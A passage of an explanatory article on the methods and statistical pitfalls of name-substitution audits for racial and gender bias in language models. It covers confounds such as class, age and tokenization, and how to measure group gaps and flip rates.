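# Confounds and statistical pitfalls in name-substitution studies of language models

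## How a name-substitution study works

A name-substitution study tests a language model for bias. The researcher gives the model the same case, such as a job application or a patient's history, several times, changing only the person's name, and compares the answers. If the model recommends an interview for Greg more often than for Jamal on the same résumé, the name may have affected the answer. This difference alone doesn't show that race affected it, because a reader can infer more than race and gender from a name, and because a model's answers also change for reasons unrelated to the name.

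Researchers have run such studies on hiring, lending, medical triage, price negotiation and everyday chat. The design comes from social science, where it is called a correspondence experiment. The investigator contacts employers or landlords only in writing, so they know only what is written about the applicant. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues write in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that researchers have used the design to study human decision-makers for at least fifty years.

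### The 2004 field experiment

Most later work copies Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* Between July 2001 and May 2002, the economists sent fictitious résumés in response to newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service.

To choose names, Bertrand and Mullainathan searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names far more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, thirty for each name, to guess the race of someone with that name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black by frequency but which many people did not identify as Black. The final list included Emily Walsh and Greg Baker for white applicants and Lakisha Washington and Jamal Jones for Black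 applicants.

Most ads received four résumés, two stronger and two weaker, and within each pair one résumé was randomly given a Black name and the other a White name. The random assignment made the comparison fair. Each résumé went out sometimes under a White name and sometimes under a Black one, so over thousands of applications the two groups had the same schooling and experience on average. Earlier experiments had sent pairs of trained actors to interviews, but training could not make two people identical, and the actors knew what the experiment was for.

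Résumés with White names received interview callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for Black names, with 2,435 résumés in each group. The gap is 3.20 percentage points, or about 50% more callbacks for White names. An extra year of work experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a White name increased callbacks as much as roughly eight extra years of experience.

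### From employers to language models

In the language-model version of the design, a model takes the employer's place. Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, did this early, with the chatbots of that year. Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, extended the design beyond hiring. They put 40 names, 14 of them from the 2004 study, into 42 prompts about things like what to offer for a used bicycle, and ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 168,000 answers. In a current version, *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) use 40 names, five models, and 12 base profiles each for hiring, lending and triage. They fixed their main test before collecting any data.

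One part of the design is easier with a language model, because a model that keeps no memory between requests can judge the same résumé under every name on the list. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so the economists had to send different résumés to each ad and rely on randomization to even out the differences.

### A small audit from start to finish

Suppose a housing charity wants to know whether a model that screens rental applications treats Black and White applicants alike. (The example and its numbers are invented.)

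The charity picks ten names that people strongly associate with White Americans and ten that they associate with Black Americans. It writes twenty rental files, each with an income, a rental history, a reference and a blank for the name. In each prompt, the charity tells the model to act as a letting agent, gives it a file, and asks for one word, "yes" or "no", on whether to offer a viewing. Putting every name in every file makes 400 prompts.

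The model reads each prompt as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose that for one file under the name Emily Walsh, "yes" has a probability of 0.62 and "no" 0.38. The output depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the next token is chosen. At temperature 1, the software draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so about 62 of 100 identical requests return "yes". At temperature 0, it takes the most probable token, so all 100 return "yes", apart from small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. If the probability of "yes" drops from 0.62 to 0.57 under another name, the answer at temperature 0 stays the same, but a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 changes it to "no".

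The next step is coding, which turns the text into numbers. "Yes" becomes 1 and "no" becomes 0, but researchers also need a rule for answers like "it depends". *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), which applies the résumé design to fourteen models, uses the first "yes" or "no" in each answer and excludes answers that contain neither.

Suppose the White names get 124 "yes" answers out of 200, or 62%, and the Black names get 114 out of 200, or 57%. The gap is 5 points, but it would probably differ if the charity repeated the study. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value, given the amount of data. For the gap between two percentages, it is the square root of (0.62 × 0.38 / 200 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 200), or 4.9 points. Going about two standard errors either way gives a 95% confidence interval of −4.6 to +14.6 points. Intervals built this way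 capture the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the names made no difference, and in this example it is about 0.31. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this gap is not statistically significant.

Applying the same formula to the 2004 callbacks gives a standard error of about 0.78 points and an interval of roughly 1.7 to 4.7 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

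The formula assumes that all 400 answers are independent, although they reuse the same twenty files and twenty names. Careful audits correct for some of this dependence. Gaebler and colleagues, for instance, treat all versions of one real application as a single cluster.

### What changes when the subject is a model

Unlike researchers who study employers, the charity can run every prompt 100 times. If the percentages stay the same, the formula now gives a standard error of half a point, an interval from 4 to 6, and a p-value very close to zero, even though the audit still uses the same twenty names and twenty files.

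Bertrand and Mullainathan could not do this, mainly because of the limited number of new job openings each week. With a model, the only limit is cost, so a study can be large enough for very small differences to become statistically significant. Gao and colleagues compared male and female names in 48,048 pairs per model. For one model, Gemma-4-31B, a gap of 0.18 percentage points in favor of women, or fewer than two applicants in a thousand, passed the 5% threshold, though not a stricter one that accounts for the number of models tested. At the callback rates of 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan would have needed about 175,000 résumés in each group for a gap that size to reach the 5% threshold. "Significant" therefore means something weaker here than a reader of field experiments would expect. It means that a difference probably exists, but whether the difference matters depends on its size.

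### Group gap and flip rate

Name-substitution studies use "bias" to mean two different quantities, which can give completely different results. The group gap is the average signed difference in outcome between two groups of names, such as the 5 points above. The flip rate is the share of cases in which changing the name changes the answer, in either direction.

Take four job applications, each judged once under a White name and once under a Black name by two imaginary models.

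| Application | Model P, White name | Model P, Black name | Model Q, White name | Model Q, Black name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Model P changes its answer on every application, so its flip rate is 100%. But each group gets two "yes" answers out of four, so the group gap is zero. Model Q changes its answer on one application, so its flip rate is 25%, and its group gap is 25 points in favor of White names.

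Let b be the number of pairs in which only the White name gets a "yes", c the number in which only the Black name does, and n the number of all pairs. The gap is (b − c)/n and the flip rate is (b + c)/n. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested, b was 953, c was 443 and n was 24,024. The flip rate was 5.8%, and the gap was 2.12 percentage points in favor of White names, though nearly a third of the flips favored the Black name.

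Real models can differ in the way P and Q do. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models assign urgency levels to 9,346 emergency cases, each in a male and a female version. The versions differed in the gender word and pronouns as well as the name, so this is not a pure name study. Mistral-Small-3.2 gave the two versions different levels in 12.7% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 12.0%. DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. For Mistral the ratio was 0.92, too close to even to call. Nemotron-3-Super flipped in 43.8% of pairs, also with a ratio of 0.92. Ranking the five models by flip rate would therefore single out Nemotron and overlook DeepSeek, which has by far the strongest tilt against women.

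A high flip rate alone is weak evidence of bias, because a model that answers partly at random will sometimes change its answer when the same prompt is run twice (how often it does this is its instability floor). Some studies still rely on it. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) mainly tests whether the flip rate exceeds 5%, across 30 areas of application and 11 models. A model can fail that test even if its answers favor neither group.

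A model with an average gap of zero can still be biased. If applications 1 and 3 in the table were for management jobs and 2 and 4 for warehouse jobs, Model P would be sorting people into jobs by race, but the average gap would not show it. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Instability Floors* that a count of flips does not show their direction, and that a signed test can miss effects that cancel across cases. An audit should report both the flip count and the signed gap, and measure the gap separately for different kinds of case.

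### What has to hold before a gap counts as an effect of race or gender

A researcher who assigns names to cases at random, or pairs every name with every case, can conclude that these names changed these answers. Concluding that the model discriminates by race also requires that the names signal race and nothing else that affects the answer, that the groups differ only in the names, and that the names, cases and runs are representative of those the claim covers.

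The name should change the reader's beliefs about the intended trait and about nothing else, a requirement methodologists call information equivalence. Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote that their effects strictly concern how racial a name sounds, and they checked whether the names also suggested social class. An employer may also miss the signal by skipping over the name. Gaebler and colleagues tested for this problem in language models by asking them to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended ones more than 90% of the time.

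How much this matters depends on the claim. Salinas and colleagues say that their audit identifies the effect of names, not the effect of race. They relate it to what US law calls disparate impact, where a practice that never mentions race still puts one group at a disadvantage without good reason. If a deployed chatbot gives people named Lakisha worse advice, they are worse off regardless of what the model associates with the name. But a claim about race, or a prediction about Black applicants with names like Michael, needs the stronger assumption.

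Even when a computer fills in the blank, something other than the name can differ between prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran report that rewording the prompts in a side experiment seemed to turn their results against Black names by 0.32 points. In this smaller sample, however, the Black names had been attached to different, weaker applications than the White names. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared names on the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01.

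The names, texts and responses in a study may also be unrepresentative. With one name per group, a quirk of that name can't be told apart from a group effect, which is why Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used two, still a small number. Twelve résumés may not resemble the ones a recruiter receives. Responses can also vary between runs. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) describes a request to ChatGPT for "5 simple projects for ece". ChatGPT sometimes answers about early childhood education and sometimes about electrical and computer engineering, in proportions that depend on whether the user's stored name is Ashley or Anthony. A single answer per name could therefore show a stereotype, its reverse or no difference. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", both names got the same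 mix of answers.

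## What a name signals besides race and gender

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a formal definition of information equivalence, the assumption that a name changes only the reader's beliefs about the intended trait. Let Z be the wording that the researcher changes, D the reader's belief about the trait under study, and B the reader's beliefs about everything in the background. Information equivalence holds if, for every reader,

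B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

Changing an applicant's name from Emily to Latoya is meant to change the race a model infers, but it may also change the age, income and birthplace it infers. If it does, the difference in the model's answers mixes the effect of race with the effects of those other inferences. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because the other inferences come with the name whichever application it is assigned to.

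Dafoe and colleagues expect the assumption to fail often, because a reader who knows roughly how the world works will revise every belief correlated with the new information. In an experiment with 3,080 Americans, the researchers described a country that was building nuclear weapons and varied whether it was a democracy. With no further details, people who read that it was a democracy also thought it was richer, more likely to be mostly Christian and more likely to be a US ally. The two groups' beliefs differed on all ten background features the researchers asked about.

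In a repeat of an earlier study of support for welfare applicants, some called Emily and some Latoya, the name changed what people believed about the applicant's background. Describing the applicant as a "poor" or "excellent" worker reduced the differences in beliefs about her work experience and criminal convictions. But the name still affected beliefs about whether she grew up poor and whether she would soon have another child.

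In the invented rental audit, White names got a "yes" 5 percentage points more often than Black names, but part of that gap could come from class. Suppose the model assumes applicants with Black names are poor 30 points more often, and offers a viewing 10 points less often to anyone it assumes is poor. Class then accounts for 0.30 × 10 = 3 points of the gap, which leaves 2 for race and everything else. The gap can also understate the effect of race, as it would if the Black names sounded younger and the model preferred young tenants.

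This kind of error occurs only if the name changes a belief and that belief changes the answer. There is much more evidence that names change beliefs than that those beliefs change answers.

### Class

In New York State birth records from 1994 to 2012, about 92% of the children given either the name DaQuan or the name Jabari had Black mothers. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) uses the pair to show that names matched on race can still differ widely in class background. Replacing Greg with DaQuan changes the class background a name suggests as well as the race.

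Gaddis also asked 7,881 people which race they associated with various names. They said "Black" 91.8% of the time for Black names in the lowest quarter by mothers' education, but only 59.5% of the time for those in the highest quarter. Keeping only the names that people reliably recognize as Black, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did, therefore tends to favor names from less educated families.

People also infer race from class. *What Race Is Lacey?* (Barlow and Lahey, 2018) found that student raters were four times as likely to call a White name Black when they thought the mother was uneducated as when they thought she was highly educated.

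The link between Black names and class is fairly recent. Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, studied more than sixteen million California births from 1961 to 2000. They scored each name from 0 to 100 with an index:

100 × P(name | Black) / [P(name | Black) + P(name | White)]

Here P(name | Black) is the share of Black children who receive the name. A score of 50 means Black and White parents choose the name equally often, and 80 means Black parents choose it four times as often. Black and White parents chose fairly similar names in the 1960s, but their choices diverged sharply in the early 1970s. The average score for Black children rose from 60.9 in 1961–67 to 71.0 in 1989–2000. Of 405 children named DeShawn, 403 were Black, compared with 6 of 2,328 named Molly.

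Fryer and Levitt found that names had become a strong signal of socioeconomic status among Black people born in the last two decades of their data. They also found that Black names are correlated with family background even after accounting for the kind of information on a résumé. An employer or a model can therefore still learn something about class from the name, even when the résumé is detailed.

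An audit depends on what readers believe about a name, which birth records don't show. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports 151,899 judgments of 1,000 full names by 11,530 people in five samples. People in three samples judged education and income, and those in the other two judged social class. They rated White names above Black names on all three measures, and Hispanic names slightly below Black names. Asian names, which were judged only on education and income, were rated level with White names or slightly higher.

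In the fifth sample, the researchers stated each person's education in sentences like "[Name] has a bachelor's degree from a public state school". Respondents still judged people with Black names to be of a lower class than people with White names and the same degree, whether it was this bachelor's degree or a high school degree. An Ivy League degree made the gap much smaller but did not remove it. These surveys asked directly about class, and Crabtree and colleagues caution that a hiring manager or landlord may not think about it unprompted.

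Researchers disagree about whether readers act on these beliefs. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names in their study. Butler and Homola (2017), in *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names*, reanalyzed an experiment in which legislators received messages under many names. They used public records to measure what each name could signal about class and political resources, and neither signal predicted who got a reply. By contrast, Landgrave and Weller (2022), in *Do Name-based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?*, found that US state legislators replied less often to people whose names suggested low status, both within and between racial groups.

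The two studies of legislators may conflict because they measured class differently. Butler and Homola used facts about the people who have a name, while Landgrave and Weller asked people what they think when they read it. Landgrave and Weller's measure is closer to what information equivalence requires. Crabtree and colleagues argue that Americans know little about real economic conditions, so records are a poor guide to their beliefs. However, Crabtree and colleagues point out that Landgrave and Weller's perception survey covered only twelve names, all male.

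### Class signals in language models

Language models associate names with class too, but the best test so far found little effect on their decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) used Chilean surnames because earlier research on Santiago had shown that high-status surnames cluster in particular families and neighborhoods. It compared ten elite surnames with ten common ones, and added ten rare surnames to check whether models were reacting to rarity instead of status.

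For each surname, eight models first divided 100 probability points among possible social backgrounds, such as more and less prestigious universities. All eight gave elite surnames more high-status points than common ones, with differences ranging from 6 points for GPT-5.4 Nano to 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash. The difference was statistically significant in seven models. All eight also gave elite surnames more high-status points than rare ones, so rarity can't explain the result.

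The models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with identical qualifications under each surname. For five models, the effect of an elite surname was smaller than 0.10 standard deviations in either direction, a margin that Abdullah X had set in advance. Gemini, which had the strongest association, scored applicants with elite surnames 0.01 points lower on average. Of the other three models, two gave results too imprecise to rule out a larger effect, and Llama 4 Maverick slightly favored elite names.

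Models with stronger associations did not reliably show larger decision effects. The correlation was 0.20, but with eight models the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to +0.8, so this is weak evidence about models in general. The results for individual models are more informative because they show that a model can link a surname to wealth and still ignore it when the prompt supplies relevant qualifications. The name might have more effect if the prompt gave less information.

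Direct questions about people in short texts bring out class stereotypes. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models 211 short biographies and changed only the first name. Eighteen models were more likely to label a person as poor if the name was Hispanic rather than White. But the average difference was only 2.2 percentage points, and after correcting for the number of tests, the difference was statistically significant in only one model.

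### Age and popularity

Emily and Lakisha sound about the same age, but Greg sounds almost nine years older than Jamal. *What Age Is in a Name?* (Johfre, 2020) asked 830 Americans to guess the ages of people with 228 first names. The average guesses were 31.5 for Emily, 31.9 for Lakisha, 38.8 for Greg and 30.1 for Jamal. Across all 36 first names in the 2004 résumé experiment, the Black names sounded significantly younger than the White ones. Employers in that experiment could also judge age from the rest of the résumé, but a short prompt to a language model may contain no other clue to age.

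Some combinations of race and age are hard to signal with a first name. Leroy was the only one of the 228 names that people clearly considered Black and placed above 40. To study how a model treats older Black applicants, a researcher will probably have to state their age. Birth records are not a safe substitute for asking people how old a name sounds, because their guesses often differ from the real average age of people with that name. Names that stayed popular for a long time, such as Anna and Catherine, sound younger than the people who have them.

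Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of age and popularity on small models run on a local computer. They gave each model a sentence with a blank, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and asked which of two first names fitted better. The names came from the 500 most popular for each sex in the 1980s and the 2010s. The abstract mentions six models, but the paper's 300,000 answers come from five, with 60,000 each.

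All five models favored female names and more popular names, and four favored names from the 1980s. Race had the weakest effect, and two models leaned slightly away from White names. The average coefficients in Bhetwal and colleagues' regression correspond to the following changes in the odds of choosing a name (the probability of choosing it divided by the probability of not choosing it).

| Characteristic of the name | Average change in odds | Models with an effect in this direction |
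|---|---|---|
| Female rather than male | × 1.7 | 5 of 5 |
| Older rather than younger | × 1.4 | 4 of 5 |
| More popular | × 1.3 | 5 of 5 |
| More typically White | × 1.1 | 3 of 5 |

The exact ranking is only a rough guide, because it depends on the units the researchers used to measure each characteristic. The preference for older names is also partly common sense. A 45th birthday, a 20-year school reunion and contributions to a retirement account all suit someone born in the 1980s better than someone born in the 2010s. Still, if researchers compare popular White names from one generation with less popular Black names from another, they could easily mistake an effect of age or popularity for an effect of race. Popularity also affects how often a name appears in a model's training text, which can cause separate errors.

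### Religion, caste and region

Omar Haddad and Elias Haddad could both be Lebanese, but Omar suggests a Muslim family and Elias a Christian one. Comparing the two would vary religion while keeping Arab origin roughly constant, whereas comparing Omar with Greg would also change ethnicity and probably beliefs about whether the person is an immigrant.

Törnberg made the second kind of comparison, between names typical of Arab or Middle Eastern people and names typical of White Americans. All 19 models were more likely to call the person with the Arab name hireable, by 7.6 percentage points on average. But 16 of them were less likely to call that person warm, by an average of 2.4 points. The names caused these differences, but we can't tell from the results whether the models responded to religion or to ethnicity.

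Indian surnames raise a similar problem. Many Indian readers will take Sharma as a Brahmin surname and Paswan as a surname of Dalits, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. Paswan also suggests the state of Bihar, so an audit of caste bias that used this pair would vary region as well. The audit would need pairs of surnames from the same state, chosen by people who know their local meanings.

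What a surname signals also depends on where the reader thinks the person lives. *Last Name Selection in Audit Studies* (Crabtree and Chykina, 2018) shows that the probability that someone with a given surname is of a particular race depends on the racial makeup of the area. Suppose a surname is ten times as common among Black people as among White people, and every resident of an area is Black or White. If half the residents are Black, someone with this surname has a 91% probability of being Black. If only 5% of residents are Black, the probability is 34%. Adding a city to a prompt could therefore change how strongly the surname signals race.

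### Migration and perceived foreignness

Kevin Nguyen and Thanh Nguyen share a Vietnamese surname, but a reader is more likely to think that Thanh grew up abroad. A model might then assume that Thanh speaks English less well or needs a work visa. Landgrave and Weller found that names change beliefs about whether a person is a migrant, as well as about their minority status and class.

Researchers usually look for first names that are common in one group and rare in others, which makes this problem worse for Asian Americans. In the California records, Fryer and Levitt found that American-born Asian parents and White parents mostly chose the same kinds of names. Only about a tenth of American-born Asians had names that were rare among White people. A first name that clearly signals "Asian" is therefore unusual for an Asian American born in the United States, and is likely to signal migration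 too.

In Törnberg's data, 17 of the 19 models were more likely to call people with Asian names intelligent, but 18 were less likely to call them confident, and 18 less likely to call them sociable. This pattern, one of the clearest in the data, fits a familiar stereotype of Asian Americans, but it also fits an assumption that the person is a newcomer speaking a second language. The study selected the names most distinctive for each group, so it can't separate these explanations. Repeating it with names like Kevin Nguyen would help.

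Black names have a milder version of the same problem. Gaddis reports that only 18.9% of Black children born in New York between 1994 and 2012 had a name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did. Results for distinctively Black names may not apply to the other four-fifths of these children.

### Should researchers hold class constant?

Many researchers treat class as a confound, something that varies with race and distorts the estimate of race's effect. They argue that if a model rejects an applicant named Lakisha because her name suggests she is poor, it would also reject a poor White applicant, so calling this racial bias misdescribes the problem. That label could also lead to the wrong fix, since training a model to ignore race might not change how it treats people who appear poor.

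Others reply that assumptions about class are part of how racial discrimination works. If a model assumes that Black rental applicants are poor and rejects them for that reason, they lose the apartment because of their race. A study that held class constant would miss this harm. Crabtree and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Maya Sen and Omar Wasow that describes race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of connected traits that can't always be separated. They warn that controlling for class can bias the result if beliefs about race cause beliefs about class.

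The formal definition of information equivalence doesn't settle whether family income is a confound when a name signals race. The definition limits background beliefs to things that the trait under study does not affect. In a study of democracy, for example, a country's location qualifies because becoming a democracy doesn't change it. Family income is different because race has affected what American families could earn and own. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that race is especially difficult here, since it is hard to imagine a process that assigns it at random while leaving the rest of a person's life unchanged.

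A name can suggest poverty in two ways. A reader may think DaQuan is poor because he is Black, and would then think the same of Jabari. Or the reader may know that less educated parents tend to choose the name DaQuan, which is no reason to think Jabari is poor. The argument for keeping class in the measurement applies only to the first inference. The second depends on which Black names the researcher picked, and there is no good reason to count it as an effect of race.

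In *Signaling Class*, Gaddis (2023) compared 82,321 judgments of names by 7,695 people with birth records. The class of the parents who typically choose a name strongly affected the perceived class of Black names but only slightly affected that of White names. Researchers should therefore avoid using only Black names typical of poor families.

### Choosing better names and varying class separately

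One remedy is to choose names that people have already rated. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 last names, along with ratings on 26 social and personal characteristics for 336 of the first names. The ratings on these characteristics varied widely even among names of the same race and gender, so researchers have some room to choose names that differ in race and little else. Researchers can also use Johfre's ratings to match names on perceived age. Brad and Darnell both sound about 34 or 35, and Katie and Tamika both sound about 30.

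These are human ratings, and a model may associate the same names with different traits. An auditor can ask the model the same questions in separate prompts: how old, how rich and how religious a person with each name is likely to be. The Chilean results suggest treating the answers only as a warning sign, since a strong association may not affect decisions.

Matching names on class has a drawback, because Black names from more educated families are harder to recognize as Black. For example, landlords might ignore class but offer viewings 5 percentage points less often to applicants they recognize as Black. At the recognition rates Gaddis found, names from the least educated quarter would produce a gap of 5 × 0.918 = 4.6 points, and names from the most educated quarter a gap of 5 × 0.595 = 3.0 points. (This assumes that no one mistakes a White name for a Black one.) A researcher could easily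 mistake the 1.6-point difference for an effect of class.

An extreme case is a 2015 résumé study led by Rajeev Darolia, which found no racial discrimination. *Study suggests researchers look more closely at connections between names and race* (Wolf, 2017) reports that the study gave Black applicants the first names Chloe and Ryan to avoid signaling class, and relied on the surnames Washington and Jefferson to signal race. Employers may not have noticed the racial signal, since people in Gaddis's survey saw White first names as White 67.9% of the time even with a Black surname.

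Another remedy is to vary class and race separately, by stating each applicant's occupation or education and pairing each occupation or education level with every name. The rental audit might then produce results like these (again invented).

| Occupation in the file | "Yes" for White names | "Yes" for Black names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 62% | 57% | 5 points |
| Warehouse worker | 55% | 52% | 3 points |
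| Dentist | 75% | 73% | 2 points |

The gap that remains when the occupation is fixed is called the controlled direct effect. Here it is 2 or 3 points, which suggests that assumptions about occupation produce the other 2 or 3 points of the original gap. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) develops designs of this kind, in which some participants receive the extra information and others don't. Reporting all three rows also avoids having to settle the dispute about class, because readers who count class assumptions as part of racial bias can use the first row and those who don't can use the others.

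However, the stated detail has to change the right belief and nothing else. In the Emily and Latoya experiment, beliefs about the applicant's childhood still differed by name after her work was described. Similarly, even if the prompt describes two applicants as dentists, a model may still associate one name with wealthier parents who could help with the rent. To check, the charity would also have to ask the model about family wealth with the occupation in the prompt.

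## Name frequency, tokenization and whether the model infers the intended group

A language model processes names as tokens, and some names take more tokens than others. The tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, made up largely of strings that are common in written text. Emily is usually in the vocabulary, so it is a single token, but a tokenizer may split the variant Emilee into "Emi" and "lee", which the model has to combine. The rarer spelling usually also appears less often in the training data, so the model has had less opportunity to learn about people with that name.

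Name frequency and tokenization both correlate with race in American name lists. White Americans are the largest group, so their names appear more often in text, while researchers choose Black names partly because they are rare among White people. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, found that White names and male names were much more likely than others to be a single token for BERT, an early language model. Name length also affects tokenization. In their data, Black first names averaged 6.5 letters and Asian ones 4.4, which may explain why many Asian names are also single tokens in some vocabularies. A gap between results for White and Black names could therefore partly reflect the difference between common single-token names and rare names split into several tokens.

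### Separating token count from race

To separate the effects of demographic group and token count, An and Rudinger took up to 30 names for every combination of four racial or ethnic groups, two genders and three token counts, 686 names in all. They trained BERT to answer multiple-choice questions about social situations in which the person's name should not matter. Then they counted how often the model chose a wrong answer containing a particular word. When the person was called Nichelle, the model chose wrong answers containing "violent" 183 times out of 5,457, or about 3%.

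Repeating this for 736 words gave each name a profile of 736 success rates. To compare two sets of names, An and Rudinger averaged three random profiles from each set and assigned every name to the set with the nearer average. If the model treated both sets alike, about half the assignments would be correct. For BERT, nearly all were correct in most comparisons. The method perfectly separated one-token Black female names from one-token White female names, so token count can't fully explain racial differences. But it also separated names of the same race and gender by token count. Two other early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, showed a similar but weaker pattern.

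The design doesn't hold frequency constant. One-token names were also more common in the training text, so frequency may explain part of the apparent effect of token count. The test shows that two sets of names have different profiles, but not how large the difference is or which group it favors.

### Tokenization in newer models

In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked nearly half a million first names against the tokenizers of twelve models, including GPT-5. Among 7,469 common names with a clear link to one group, 47.2% of White names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of Black names. After adjusting for frequency and length, the odds of being a single token were still 0.42 times as high for a Black name as for a White one. The researchers measured frequency by the number of Florida voters with each name because they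 could not see how often the names occur in the training data. The remaining gap may therefore only reflect that books and websites mention Black people's names less often than expected from how many people have them.

Nayeem and Rafiei also built 200 pairs of names, each with one single-token name and one name of two or three tokens. The names in each pair came from the same racial and gender group and had similar frequency and length. They gave three small open models a file on a person, such as a fellowship applicant, that ended with "In one adjective, [NAME] seems", and calculated a score from the probabilities of adjectives such as "excellent" and "weak". In the models' middle layers, single-token names scored higher for fellowships, hiring and lending, and for how worrying a patient's condition seemed. Qwen3-4B accounted for most of the average effect.

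Most of this advantage did not reach the output. By the final layer, the fellowship difference was no longer statistically significant, the hiring and medical differences had reversed, and only the lending difference kept its direction. Because an audit measures the output, these results give no reason to expect token count to consistently help or hurt a group, but they suggest that it can add error in either direction. Even with matched pairs, the cause could be how often each name appeared in training rather than the number of tokens.

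An auditor can easily run each name through the model's tokenizer, then either choose lists with the same mix of token counts or report results separately for one-token and longer names. The check has to be repeated for each model, since Nancy is one token for BERT and two for GPT-2. It also has to use the name exactly as it appears in the prompt. GPT-5's tokenizer has a single token for 13,575 of the names in at least one combination of capitalization and spacing, but for only 6,769 in the usual form, capitalized and after a space.

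Using only one-token names would be simpler, but it leaves few Black names, and these may be weaker signals of race. As with class, whether token count is a confound depends on the claim. An and Rudinger point out that unequal treatment caused by tokenization would still be unfair. The finding would only suggest a different fix.

### Does the model infer race from the name?

Gaebler and colleagues asked models to state a person's race. This is a manipulation check, which tests whether an experiment's subjects noticed what the researcher changed. Models mostly passed it on job applications, but they recognized far fewer names in ordinary requests for advice.

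Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, ran the largest comparison of names with other cues, using 14.8 million prompts. (Construct validity means that a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture.) The prompts asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request, or whether some treatment was illegal. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, with four kinds of cue:

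- a first name, in a line of stored memory such as "User name is Tyrone"
- dialect, with the question translated into African American Vernacular English
- an earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real Black or White American
- an explicit label in the memory line, such as "User is a Black male"

They then showed the models the same prompts and asked whether the user was Black, White or unknown. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the prompt had a Black cue.

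| Cue | LLaMA-3.1 8B | OLMo2-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

The choice of names made a large difference. GPT-5.2's figure was 35.6% with a list of names like Jamarcus and Laquanda, but 8.6% with a list that was chosen using Elder and Hayes's ratings and included Lakisha and Jamal but also Wanda and Natasha.

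These percentages probably understate what the models associate with the names. The instruction listed phrasing, cultural references and health concerns as things to look at, but not names. It also allowed "unknown" as an answer, and a model may give that answer to avoid guessing someone's race.

*Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) shows that a model's willingness to infer race from a name can vary widely with the model and the prompt. Models were asked to classify North Carolina voters, whose race is on record, from their names. Given only a first name, Claude Haiku 4.5 named a race for 9.9% of voters and Gemini 2.5 Flash for 56.7%. With the full name, the shares rose to 53.8% and 91.7%. When four wordings were tested on the same 200 voters, Haiku's share ranged from 1% to 82%. Adding the voter's county made the name more informative, yet Haiku answered less often, perhaps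 because the request looked more like a question about an identifiable person. A manipulation check should therefore try several wordings and count refusals separately from "unknown" answers.

### Similar answers for Black and White names

Tonneau and colleagues also measured how each cue changed the advice. For every question, they subtracted the answer given without a cue from the average answer given with one. They then correlated these shifts across questions. The correlation was about 0.99 between Black and White names, where 1 would be a perfect match, but only about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same racial group. The kind of cue therefore changed the answers more than the race it was meant to signal.

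A correlation of 0.99 does not prove that the two groups got equal treatment. If Black names lowered every answer by two points relative to White names, the correlation would still be 1. Each group's shift is its answer minus the same no-cue answer, so random variation in the no-cue answer also raises the correlation. The average answers are better evidence of equal treatment, and for names these were usually close to equal.

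### Inferred race and cued race

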